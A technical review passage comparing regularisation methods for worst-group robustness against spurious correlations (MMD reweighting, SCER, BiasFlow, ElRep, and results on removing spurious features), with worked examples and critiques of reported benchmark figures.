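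The two-feature example shows why reweighting matters. Makar and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, limiting the MMD caps the weight along the line between the average inputs for the two values of the spurious feature. After reweighting, the core feature averages zero for both values, so the cap applies only to b, much as γ does. Without reweighting, the core feature averages +α for one value and −α for the other. The penalty then acts on αa + b, which training can reduce by shrinking the core weight a or by making b negative.

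Makar and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and sex as the spurious feature. In training, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without findings. With reweighting and weight decay, the score was 0.86 on data like the training set and 0.69 on data where sex did not predict pneumonia. Replacing weight decay with the MMD penalty changed these scores to 0.85 and 0.75. With the MMD penalty but no reweighting, they were only 0.75 and 0.70.

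### SCER: separating spurious and core directions

SCER, a newer method, uses group averages instead of whole distributions. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compute the mean embedding for each group, where an embedding is the list of numbers that a network passes to its last layer. On Waterbirds, the spurious direction is the difference between the mean embeddings for water and land backgrounds among birds of the same kind, averaged over the two kinds. The core direction is the difference between the mean embeddings for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background, averaged over the two backgrounds.

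The last layer uses a weight vector β to turn an embedding into a score. The spurious term is

s = βᵀΔ_spur / (2√(βᵀΣβ))

where Δ_spur is the spurious direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. βᵀΔ_spur is the change in the average score when the background changes and the kind of bird does not, and √(βᵀΣβ) is the standard deviation of the score. The core term c has the same form, with the core direction in place of Δ_spur. Training minimises

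group DRO loss + λ_spur × 2s − λ_core × 2c

with s and c averaged over the weight vectors of the different classes.

A theorem connects these terms to worst-group error. It covers two classes and two backgrounds, and assumes that the embeddings in every group are normally distributed with the same covariance. It also assumes that the minority groups are almost absent from training and that the decision threshold lies midway between the two majority groups. The average majority score is then c + s standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, and the average minority score is c − s. The error rates are

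majority groups: Φ(−c − s)

minority groups: Φ(−c + s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The minority groups are the worst as long as s is positive.

Suppose the core term is 1.0. A spurious term of 0.6 gives an error of 34.5% in the minority groups and 5.5% in the majority groups. With a spurious term of zero, the error is 15.9% in both. If the majority groups make up 95% of the data, removing the spurious term raises the average error from about 7% to 16%, even though it more than halves the worst-group error.

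The penalty does not always raise the average error. If it also strengthened the core term to 1.48, the average error would stay at 7% even with the spurious term removed. The average error can also fall if the model starts out relying far too much on the spurious feature. With c fixed at 1.0, the average error is lowest at s = 1.47, so a model that starts above that value has a lower average error as s falls toward it.

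The theorem describes the error for given values of s and c, but does not show that the penalty will change them as intended. The training loss also differs from the theorem in two ways. It takes the absolute value of every coordinate when it computes the differences between group means, whereas the proof uses signed differences. It also averages over the classes' weight vectors, and with two classes the ordinary classification loss pushes these in exactly opposite directions, so their contributions partly cancel. The evidence for SCER is therefore mainly experimental.

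Park and colleagues varied each λ on CelebA and on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label for 95% of training images. They tried only three values and reported only average and worst-group accuracy.

| Setting | ColorMNIST average | ColorMNIST worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both λ = 0 | 72.3% | 70.7% | 91.4% | 89.0% |
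| λ_core = 0, λ_spur fixed | 72.8% | 71.6% | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| λ_core = 0.5, λ_spur fixed | 73.0% | 72.2% | 92.7% | 91.4% |
| λ_core = 1, λ_spur fixed | 73.3% | 72.0% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| λ_spur = 0, λ_core fixed | 72.8% | 71.6% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| λ_spur = 0.5, λ_core fixed | 72.3% | 71.6% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| λ_spur = 1, λ_core fixed | 73.5% | 72.8% | 92.0% | 90.7% |

Average accuracy never fell below its value without the penalty. This is unsurprising on ColorMNIST, because the test set reverses the correlation between colour and label. The groups that are rare in training make up about 90% of the test images, so the average mostly measures the groups that the penalty should help. There was also little room for improvement, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, which limits accuracy to about 75%.

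CelebA's test set resembles its training set, so the steady average there needs a different explanation, most likely that SCER starts from group DRO rather than ERM. Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.1% for ERM, so group DRO's average was already almost four points lower before SCER added any penalty.

The CelebA sweep provides little evidence about the effect of the spurious penalty itself. Raising λ_spur from 0 to 1 moved worst-group accuracy from 91.0% to 90.7%, which is within the noise. The larger change, from 89.0% with both λ = 0 to about 91%, may partly reflect a difference in set-up. The figures for "both λ = 0" are identical to the group DRO results that Park and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark, whereas the other rows come from their own runs.

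A similar problem affects the main comparison on Waterbirds, where SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% and group DRO 78.6%. When Park and colleagues compared SCER with group DRO stopped early, the lead shrank to 1.0 point on Waterbirds and 1.3 points on CelebA, though it was 4.4 points on MultiNLI. SCER helped most when minority examples were extremely scarce. With a 99% colour correlation on ColorMNIST, the smallest group had 138 training images, and SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for group DRO. With one group missing from training, SCER reached 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%.

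### BiasFlow: pulling group means together

SCER's spurious term depends on the last layer as well as the embedding. A network can therefore reduce it by turning the last-layer weights away from the background direction while the embedding still separates the backgrounds. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, proposed a penalty on the features alone. For each label, it takes the squared distance between the mean features for the two values of the spurious attribute:

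average over labels of ‖μ(y, 1) − μ(y, 0)‖² / d

Here μ(y, 1) and μ(y, 0) are the two means for label y, and d is the number of features. On CelebA, the penalty pulls the mean features of blond men towards those of blond women, and does the same for non-blond men and women. It matches only the means, so the groups can still differ in other ways. Unlike SCER's terms, it also depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature and doubling the last-layer weights cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the predictions.

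Training estimates the means from small batches, which is a problem for rare groups. If a batch contains fewer than two examples of a group, the method uses a stored running average, which gives the network no gradient for that group. At CelebA's training proportions, a random batch of 128 images contains two or more blond men only about 30% of the time. So in most batches, the penalty can only move the mean for blond women towards a stored and possibly outdated mean for blond men.

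The penalty strength follows a fixed schedule. It is zero during a warm-up, which lasts five passes through the data by default. It then rises to its maximum, either at once or linearly over a chosen share of training. An optional setting switches the penalty off before training ends. The maximum was 20 for most methods and 1 for JTT, which trains a model twice, the second time giving extra weight to the examples it got wrong the first time.

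Deng and colleagues varied the maximum on CelebA with ResNet-18, using a single random seed. They combined the penalty with several existing methods, including DFR, which refits the last layer on group-balanced data, and DebiAN, which trains a second network to discover biases. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | No penalty | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
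| ERM | 38.3% | 48.9% | 55.6% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| DFR | 79.6% | 75.6% | 79.4% | 81.1% | 77.2% |
| DebiAN | 66.5% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 77.2% | 46.7% |
| JTT | 75.7% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 0.0% |

Under ERM, larger penalties gave better results throughout the range, but DebiAN and JTT collapsed at λ = 30. Part of JTT's collapse came from choosing the saved model with the best average validation accuracy. Choosing by worst-group accuracy instead gave 73.9%. The table's single-seed results probably also overstate the penalty's benefit. Over three seeds, with models chosen by worst-group accuracy, the penalty raised ERM from 43.9% to 54.6%, less than half the gain in the table at the same λ.

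The sweep does not include average accuracies, so it does not show how much accuracy the majority groups lost. A test on UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object are spurious clues to the type of car, gives a rough indication. The penalty raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 82.7%, while accuracy on data distributed like the training set fell from 97.5% to 96.4%.

### Retraining the last layer on biased data

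Deng and colleagues' most informative experiment tests whether robustness lies in the features or only in the last layer. They froze the features of trained CelebA networks, discarded the last layer and trained a new one on the ordinary, biased training data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% with its original last layer to 40.7% with the new one, close to the 40.0% for features trained with ERM. Adding the penalty to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy with the new last layer to 64.1%.

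Group DRO's robustness therefore seems to lie largely in its last layer, and the penalty moved some of it into the features. A new last layer trained on group-balanced data reached 81.3% on group DRO's features without the penalty and 84.4% with it, so both sets of features contained enough information about hair. The benefit was much less clear for other methods. On ERM features, the penalty raised the result of biased retraining from 40.0% to 44.6%, but the latter figure had a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

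The penalty also left some information about gender in the features, though it removed much of what was readily available. A linear classifier trained to predict gender from group DRO's features was 92.5% accurate without the penalty and 72.2% accurate with it. Always answering "woman" would be about 61% accurate on the test set.

Several other results were negative:

- After 30 more passes of ordinary ERM training with the whole network unfrozen, group DRO fell to 42.6% without the penalty and 44.4% with it. Only DFR kept a large advantage, 63.5% against 43.7%, and its results varied widely between seeds.
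- When Deng and colleagues reused the frozen features to predict smiling, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy for group DRO from 74.0% to 79.6% but lowered it for JTT, DebiAN and one other method.
- The penalty damaged information about other attributes. For group DRO, accuracy in detecting lipstick fell by 20.6 points, which is understandable given how closely lipstick follows gender in CelebA. With DebiAN, accuracy in detecting an open mouth fell by 13.2 points, although that attribute has little to do with gender.

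With the larger ResNet-50, the penalty did not reduce the distance between group means under group DRO, and worst-group accuracy rose by only half a point. Deng and colleagues did not compare their method with SCER, so it is unclear which penalty works better.

### When removing a spurious feature hurts

In the two-feature example, the majority groups lose accuracy because of noise in the core feature at test time. Khani and Liang prove in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can hurt some groups even without noise, and even if the core features completely determine the spurious one. This happens because there are fewer training examples than features, so more than one model fits the training data perfectly, and the preference for small weights decides which one training finds.

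Their simplest case has one training example. The target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + kz₂ for some number k. The training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the target is 2. The example contains no information about the effect of z₂.

Without the spurious feature, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With it, the model can put a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and s, which halves the sum of the squared weights from 4 to 2. Because s contains kz₂, this model predicts 2z₁ + kz₂. Its error on z₂ is proportional to |k − 2|, compared with 2 for the model without s. Removing the spurious feature therefore increases the error when k is between 0 and 4.

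Adding a third core feature shows how removing the spurious feature can affect groups differently. Let the target be 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the spurious feature z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, again with one training example in which only z₁ is non-zero. The model with the spurious feature predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its z₂ term is correct, but its error on z₃ is twice that of the model without the feature. Removing the feature therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃.

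In general, removing the spurious feature increases a group's error if two conditions hold. First, the feature relates to the target in the same direction in the unseen part of the data as in the part that training covered. The unseen part is the variation among the group's members that the training examples do not contain. Second, the model's weight on the feature is less than twice the weight that would suit that group best. Khani and Liang also show that removal is not guaranteed to help even when the data are balanced so that the spurious feature and the label are unrelated.

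Neural networks trained on small datasets showed similar effects. In one experiment, a network learned to detect lipstick from 1,000 CelebA photographs, with earrings as the spurious feature. The last column of this table shows a remedy that uses unlabelled photographs.

| Group | Share of data | With earrings feature | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lipstick or earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
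| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Accuracy fell in the two groups where the presence or absence of earrings correctly predicts lipstick and rose in the two where it doesn't. The smallest group, people with earrings and no lipstick, gained most, but people with lipstick and no earrings, who make up more than a quarter of the data, also gained. In a set of online comments, removing identity words such as "gay" or "black" changed accuracy even more unevenly. Among comments containing the word "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones.

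Removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. In a linear example with two related spurious features, removing one raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. On CelebA, removing hair colour from a lipstick classifier that also used earrings lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% on people with earrings only.

The remedy is self-training. A model that uses the spurious feature first labels a large number of unlabelled examples. A second model, without access to the feature, then learns from both these labels and the original ones. In the one-example case, z₂ would vary across the unlabelled data, so the second model could learn to predict 2z₁ + kz₂ without using s.

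In the linear theory, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first, including the same mistakes on groups for which the spurious feature is misleading. Self-training did better than this on CelebA, where it recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all the gain for people with earrings only. It did less well on pairs of handwritten digits, where the right-hand digit was a spurious clue to the left-hand one. Removing the clue raised accuracy on mismatched pairs, the minority group, from 53.4% to 64.1%. Self-training then restored average accuracy to its original 92.7%, but accuracy on mismatched pairs fell to 56.7%, losing most of the gain.

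## A penalty on the norms of learned features

The targeted penalties above require someone to identify the spurious feature and label it in the training data, but Elastic Representation (ElRep) does not. Wen and colleagues penalise the size of all the features in a network's last layer, expecting spurious features to shrink more than core ones. They still use group labels in the validation data to choose the version of each network with the highest worst-group accuracy.

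### The feature matrix and its norms

Networks train on small batches of images. ElRep arranges the last-layer features of a batch in a matrix Φ, with a row for each image and a column for each feature. The training loss is

L + λ₁ × (nuclear norm of Φ) + λ₂ × (squared Frobenius norm of Φ)

where L can be the ERM loss, the group DRO loss or another classification loss. Both norms depend on the singular values of Φ, which measure how far its rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares.

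The matrix below describes four photographs with two features. Positive numbers indicate a waterbird or a water background.

| Photograph | Bird feature | Background feature |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 | 2 |
| Landbird on land | −2 | −2 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 1 |

The rows extend furthest in the direction where both features rise together. In that direction, the four photographs' values, (bird + background)/√2, are 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0. Their squares add to 16, so the singular value is 4. In the perpendicular direction, the values, (bird − background)/√2, are 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, so the singular value is 2. The nuclear norm is therefore 4 + 2 = 6. The squared Frobenius norm is 16 + 4 = 20, which is also the sum of the squares of the eight entries. At λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.0001, the highest values that Wen and colleagues tried in their main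 experiments, the penalty is 0.006 + 0.002 = 0.008.

The nuclear norm penalty shrinks every singular value at the same rate, λ₁, until it reaches zero. The squared Frobenius norm penalty shrinks each singular value at a rate of 2λ₂ times its size, so the shrinkage slows as the value gets smaller and never removes a direction by itself.

Neither norm limits the weights of the last layer, so a network can lower both norms by shrinking its features and enlarging those weights, as it can with BiasFlow's penalty. Weight decay and early stopping limit how far it can do this, so the effect of a given λ₁ and λ₂ also depends on those settings.

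### Why a low-rank penalty might drop spurious features

The nuclear-norm part of ElRep comes from Shi, Ming and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization*. They wanted a network to extract only the information it needs to classify an image. One measure of that information is the rank of Φ, the number of its nonzero singular values. Rank is always a whole number, so training cannot lower it gradually. The nuclear norm is the usual substitute because it is the closest convex function that never exceeds the rank when all singular values are at most 1.

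In the example, a network could reduce the rank from two to one in several ways:

| What the network keeps | Nuclear norm | Squared Frobenius norm | Photographs it can classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 6 | 20 | 4 of 4 |
| Bird only | 3.16 | 10 | 4 of 4 |
| Background only | 3.16 | 10 | 2 of 4 |
| Only the direction where both rise together | 4 | 16 | 2 of 4 |

The penalty is the same whether the model keeps only the bird or only the background. The classification loss therefore determines which is preferred, and it differs between the two only on photographs with a misleading background.

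Shi and colleagues therefore rely on the hypothesis that spurious features correlate less with the label than core features do. This condition is easy to meet in CelebA, where gender is a poor guide to hair colour. It is harder to meet in Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, so the network's bird features would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

The penalty can work well where the hypothesis holds. In a simulation by Shi and colleagues, the sign of one input always matched the label, while the sign of another matched it 70% of the time in training and 30% at test. A linear network was 76% accurate on the test data when trained with ERM and 94% accurate when trained with the nuclear-norm penalty. Shi and colleagues also prove that, for one data distribution and unlimited training data, ERM with weight decay can do worse than random guessing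 in a new domain, while ERM with a limit on the rank makes no errors.

The gains were smaller on real images. Shi and colleagues tested the penalty on five datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark that measures accuracy on kinds of images missing from training, such as those in a different artistic style. Adding the nuclear norm penalty to ERM raised mean accuracy from 63.3% to 65.0%. This is evidence of better generalisation to new domains, but it does not necessarily mean better accuracy on minority groups.

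*Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features* (Zhong, Pan and Lei, 2024) reports results for the nuclear-norm penalty on four of these datasets at two strengths. Lei also co-wrote the ElRep paper. At λ = 0.1, mean accuracy was 0.3 to 1.8 points higher than ERM's on every dataset. At λ = 0.01, it fell from 78.6% to 47.3% on VLCS and from 47.9% to 34.6% on Terra Incognita. A weaker penalty should not do so much more damage than a stronger one, so some of these runs probably failed for another reason, which makes it harder to judge how reliable the method is.

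### Why it might also drop useful features

Core features often correlate with one another. Most photographs that show a bird's head also show its wing, so a network can classify nearly all of them from the head alone. A low-rank penalty encourages the network to rely on the head, and it may then fail when a branch hides the head. Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a jaeger, a waterbird, on a land background. Heat maps of the pixels that contributed to the prediction included the background under ERM, concentrated on the head with the nuclear norm, and covered the head and wing with both norms. A single picture is only weak evidence that the penalties have these effects in general.

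ElRep is based on the elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2005 for regression. An ℓ1 penalty (lasso), which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, tends to keep one of two correlated features and set the other's weight to zero. The elastic net adds an ℓ2 penalty (ridge), which tends to spread the weight across both. ElRep applies the same two penalties to singular values. *Elastic-Net Regularization of Singular Values for Robust Subspace Learning* had already used that combination to find low-dimensional structure in corrupted data.

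Wen and colleagues' Proposition 5.2 makes the comparison exact for linear regression. Suppose two features have correlation ρ with each other and none with the remaining features. Without a penalty, their weights would be u and v, where 0 < u < v. The loss is half the mean squared error, plus λ₁ times the sum of the absolute weights, plus λ₂/2 times the sum of the squared weights. With the ℓ1 penalty alone, both features keep a positive weight if

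λ₁ < (1 + ρ)u

With the combined penalty, both keep a positive weight if

λ₁ < [(1 + λ₂ − ρ²)u + λ₂ρv] / (1 + λ₂ − ρ)

The limit for the combined penalty is higher by λ₂ρ(v − u)/(1 + λ₂ − ρ), so there is always a range of λ₁ in which the combined penalty keeps a feature that the ℓ1 penalty drops.

When ρ = 0.9, u = 0.2, v = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the limits are 0.38 for the ℓ1 penalty and 0.74 for the combined one. At λ₁ = 0.5, the ℓ1 penalty gives weights of 0 and 0.68, while the combined penalty gives 0.12 and 0.52.

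This sharing helps when the two features are a head and a wing. But the proposition applies equally to a wing and a background, and the ridge example showed that sharing then puts weight on the spurious feature. In the noiseless two-feature example with α = 0.9, the unpenalised weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. An ℓ1 penalty with λ₁ = 0.1 lowers the core weight to 0.90 and leaves the spurious weight at zero. The ℓ2 penalty preserves useful features, but here it also brings back the spurious one. Adding it with λ₂ = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.68 and 0.18, and the output falls from 0.90 to 0.85 on the majority groups and to 0.50 on the minority groups.

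Zhong and colleagues argue that a model should keep features whose relation to the label varies only slightly between domains, as well as those for which it never varies. This supports a less severe penalty than the nuclear norm alone, provided something else identifies the features whose relation to the label varies a lot, since the Frobenius norm does not identify them.

### What the error bound covers

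Wen and colleagues also prove a bound, Theorem 5.1, in support of their claim that ElRep does little harm to ordinary accuracy. It concerns linear regression on data from T training domains, with n examples from each. The same true weights generate the labels in every domain, apart from random noise. With suitable penalty strengths, the fitted model's average excess error on new data from the training domains is, with high probability, at most of order

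σR√V / √(nT) + k⁴R²V / (nT)

Here σ measures the label noise, R is the sum of the absolute values of the true weights, V bounds the total variance of the features, and k measures how often extreme feature values occur. The bound omits constants and logarithmic factors, and it shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

The proof sets both "suitable penalty strengths" in proportion to the effect of the label noise, so they shrink roughly as 1/√(nT), and four times as much data halves them. The theorem shows that a small and shrinking penalty is harmless on average. It does not cover a fixed penalty, or one that a user raises to help the minority groups. Its penalty also applies to the weights of a linear model, whereas ElRep penalises features that a network learns.

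The theorem also does not guarantee low error on minority groups, because the average error can be small even when the error in a small group is large. Wen and colleagues leave performance outside the training domains to future work, because analysing it would require assumptions about the test domain.

### A simulation with known features

Wen and colleagues used a simulation to check which features each penalty keeps. They generated data from three training domains and one unseen domain, with 100 core features, 300 spurious features and 100 "nuanced" features that depend partly on the domain. Since the last layer was fixed and the features were linear, the nuclear and Frobenius norms reduced to ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on 500 coefficients. There were only 360 training examples, so a model without a penalty could fit them almost perfectly. The table gives mean squared errors over 50 runs.

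| Penalty | Training data | New data from the training domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 29.30 | 63.90 |
| ℓ1 | 0.22 | 3.29 | 12.82 |
| ℓ2 | 0.10 | 3.59 | 13.62 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 0.17 | 3.16 | 11.77 |

Each of the three penalties removed most of the error in both the training domains and the unseen one, so the main benefit came from less overfitting. The combined penalty had the lowest error, but in the unseen domain its error was only about 1 lower than that of ℓ1, a small difference given the reported uncertainty of about 4 in each figure.

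The ℓ1 penalty alone set 49.3% of the core coefficients and 67.6% of the spurious coefficients to zero. With the combined penalty, these shares fell to 34.8% and 56.0%. The number of core features kept rose from about 51 to 65 and the number of spurious features from about 97 to 132, more than two extra spurious features for each extra core one. These counts do not measure the size of the coefficients, and the spurious ones may have been small. Wen and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest managing it by adjusting the two penalty strengths.

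### Results on the standard datasets

Wen and colleagues added ElRep to several existing methods on real data, including upweighting and progressive data expansion (PDE). Upweighting multiplies each group's loss by a factor that is larger for smaller groups. PDE, from *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), first trains on a group-balanced subset and then gradually adds the remaining data. One of the datasets was CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic identities are the spurious features. ElRep also raised worst-group accuracy on subsampled data.

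| Dataset | Method | Worst group | Worst group with ElRep | Average | Average with ElRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 70.0% | 79.8% | 97.1% | 89.5% |
| Waterbirds | Upweighting | 88.0% | 89.1% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 86.7% | 88.8% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | PDE | 90.3% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | ERM | 45.0% | 52.6% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| CelebA | Upweighting | 83.3% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 92.4% |
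| CelebA | Group DRO | 86.3% | 91.4% | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| CelebA | PDE | 91.0% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 58.2% | 60.5% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 69.4% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 79.0% |
| CivilComments | PDE | 71.5% | 71.7% | 86.3% | 80.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every row, by almost 10 points for ERM on Waterbirds and by about 5 points for group DRO on CelebA. The gains were tiny for PDE, which was already the strongest method.

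However, Wen and colleagues copied all the figures without ElRep from earlier papers. They kept those papers' code and settings and changed only the penalty, which makes the comparison better than most that rely on copied figures. Even so, results for the same method can differ widely between research groups. In the benchmark figures that Park and colleagues quote, plain ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% on CelebA, 10 points higher than ERM with ElRep, and an average accuracy of 95.1%, only slightly lower than with ElRep.

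The more reliable comparisons are between models that Wen and colleagues trained themselves. They tried ERM with each norm separately, with both, and with ordinary weight decay on the last layer. The ranges are about √3 times smaller than those in the main results, so they are probably standard errors over three runs.

| Penalty added to ERM | Waterbirds worst group | Waterbirds average | CelebA worst group | CelebA average |
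|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weight decay | 78.9% ± 0.6 | 89.7% | 44.8% ± 3.4 | 95.8% |
| Frobenius norm only | 78.0% ± 0.3 | 89.0% | 43.9% ± 4.0 | 95.5% |
| Nuclear norm only | 78.8% ± 0.3 | 89.6% | 44.1% ± 4.7 | 95.5% |
| Both norms (ElRep) | 79.8% ± 0.4 | 89.5% | 52.6% ± 0.8 | 95.5% |

On Waterbirds, weight decay accounts for 8.9 of the 9.8 points that ElRep appears to add to ERM. Either weight decay works almost as well as ElRep, or much of the rise comes from some other difference between these runs and the copied baseline. The paper does not include a run with no added penalty, which would have separated these explanations. The second seems more likely, because four different penalties gave nearly the same result. It would also explain why Wen and colleagues' result differs from that of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that strong weight decay cut ERM's worst-group accuracy on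 Waterbirds to 21.3%. But the results could also differ because Sagawa and colleagues applied weight decay to the whole network, while Wen and colleagues applied it only to the last layer.

The evidence for ElRep is better on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was almost 8 points higher than with weight decay and neither norm alone gave a similar gain. This fits the idea that the norms complement each other, though with three runs and standard errors of up to 4.7 points, the gain could be due to chance. The nuclear norm alone did no better than weight decay, which doesn't fit the simpler idea that a low-rank penalty removes the spurious feature.

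With group DRO on CelebA, by contrast, either norm alone raised worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 90.8%, and combining them raised it slightly further, to 91.4%. If blond men are the worst group both with and without ElRep, the full rise means that about nine more of the 180 blond men in the test set were classified correctly.

### The cost to average accuracy

Wen and colleagues say that ElRep sacrifices little overall performance. The two figures for ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds probably weight the groups differently, so the fall from 97.1% to 89.5% may not contradict this. The sizes of the test groups support that explanation.

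The 97.1% comes from Deng, Yang and colleagues, who report a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% for the same models. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the smallest groups in the test set each have 642 of the 5,794 images. If the models misclassify 30% of even one of these groups, they make about 193 errors, and the unweighted test average cannot exceed 96.7%. The 97.1% must therefore be a weighted average.

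The weights are presumably the groups' shares of the training data, as in Sagawa and colleagues' results. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the same weights. *DRoP* (2024), a paper on discarding training data, reports Waterbirds averages with and without these weights, because the weighted average fell rapidly once little training data remained.

Wen and colleagues do not say how they calculated the 89.5%, but it looks like a raw average over the test images. If it were weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, accuracy on the two large groups combined, where the background points to the right answer, would have to be no more than about 90%. Kumar's ERM run reached 98% on those groups. A raw average of 89.5% is unremarkable, since half of the test images have misleading backgrounds.

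The choice of weights matters less under group DRO and PDE, where the groups have similar accuracies. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 0.3 points with group DRO and 0.8 with PDE, which better indicates the loss of accuracy from the penalty. On CelebA, ElRep lowered ERM's average by 0.3 points compared with weight decay. That is about 60 more errors in total, although roughly 14 more blond men were classified correctly if they are the worst group in both cases. The loss of accuracy is small at the penalty strengths that Wen and colleagues chose, but it grows at higher strengths, where accuracy on non-blond faces declines.

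ElRep's apparent improvement to group DRO's average accuracy on CelebA is also doubtful. The table shows a rise from 90.5% to 92.8%, but Deng, Yang and colleagues report an average of 92.9% for what appears to be the same baseline, with the same worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. If their figure is correct, ElRep left the average almost unchanged.

CivilComments is the main exception to the claim that the penalty lowers average accuracy only slightly. With ElRep, group DRO's average accuracy fell by 10.6 points there, while its worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The copied baseline may again partly explain these differences. In the benchmark that Park and colleagues quote, group DRO has an average accuracy of 81.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 70.6%. Against those figures, ElRep's average is 2.8 points lower and its worst-group accuracy is the same.

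### ElRep on other datasets

Park and colleagues, who developed SCER, later ran ElRep with group DRO on three datasets that Wen and colleagues had not used. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor and outdoor backgrounds as the spurious feature. The version of ColorMNIST they used had an 80% correlation between colour and label.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Group DRO | Group DRO with ElRep |
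|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Worst group | 82.6% | 85.6% | 72.1% |
| MetaShift | Average | 91.3% | 91.0% | 85.9% |
| ColorMNIST | Worst group | 30.9% | 73.1% | 46.5% |
| ColorMNIST | Average | 38.2% | 73.5% | 50.3% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.8% | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 80.9% | 81.1% | 69.0% |

Adding ElRep to group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy by 9 to 27 points on all three datasets. On ColorMNIST, average accuracy was about 50%, the same as random guessing. A penalty that only traded majority-group accuracy for minority-group accuracy would not have these effects.

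The likely reason is that the penalties were far too strong. Park and colleagues list a default of 0.1 for both of ElRep's penalty strengths, λ₁ and λ₂, and a random search over values between 0 and 1. Wen and colleagues searched between 0.0001 and 0.001 for λ₁ and between 0.00001 and 0.0001 for λ₂. The default is 100 times the highest λ₁ that Wen and colleagues tried and 1,000 times the highest λ₂. A random draw between 0 and 1 would give a λ₁ of 0.001 or less only once in a thousand tries.

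ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features per image, and Park and colleagues' default batch has 108 images, so if a typical feature has a value of 0.5, the squared Frobenius norm is roughly 55,000. Multiplied by 0.1, it adds about 5,500 to a classification loss that is only 0.69 for a model guessing between two classes. At λ₂ = 0.0001, it adds about 5.5, which the network can reduce by shrinking its features moderately. Park and colleagues' results therefore show that ElRep can fail badly when its penalties are too strong, but they did not test it on these datasets at the strengths its developers used.

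## Accuracy in each group as the penalty grows

Wen and colleagues plotted each group's accuracy on CelebA while varying the strengths of ElRep's two penalties, λ₁ for the nuclear norm and λ₂ for the Frobenius norm. As either strength increased, accuracy rose on blond faces and fell on non-blond faces, for both genders. This looks more like a general shift towards predicting "blond" than weaker reliance on gender.

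### The CelebA sweep

Each strength has its own plot of accuracy against the logarithm of λ, with curves for the four groups and the average. In both plots, as λ grows, accuracy rises gradually for blond women and blond men and eventually passes the average, while it falls for non-blond women and non-blond men.

Non-blond faces make up 87% of the test set, so the average stays close to the accuracy on those faces. At the strong end of the sweep, both blond groups are above the average, so accuracy on non-blond faces as a whole must be below it. The classifier is therefore more accurate on the rare class than on the common one. In the two-feature example with a targeted penalty, by contrast, the majority and minority outputs met without crossing.

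Wen and colleagues plot the accuracies from the sweep but do not list them, and they describe the range of λ only as "reasonable". They do not say which training method they combined with ElRep, or how they set one penalty's strength while varying the other's. How far the blond curves must rise depends heavily on the training method. In the main results with ElRep, worst-group accuracy was about 43 points below average accuracy for ERM but 1.4 points below it for group DRO.

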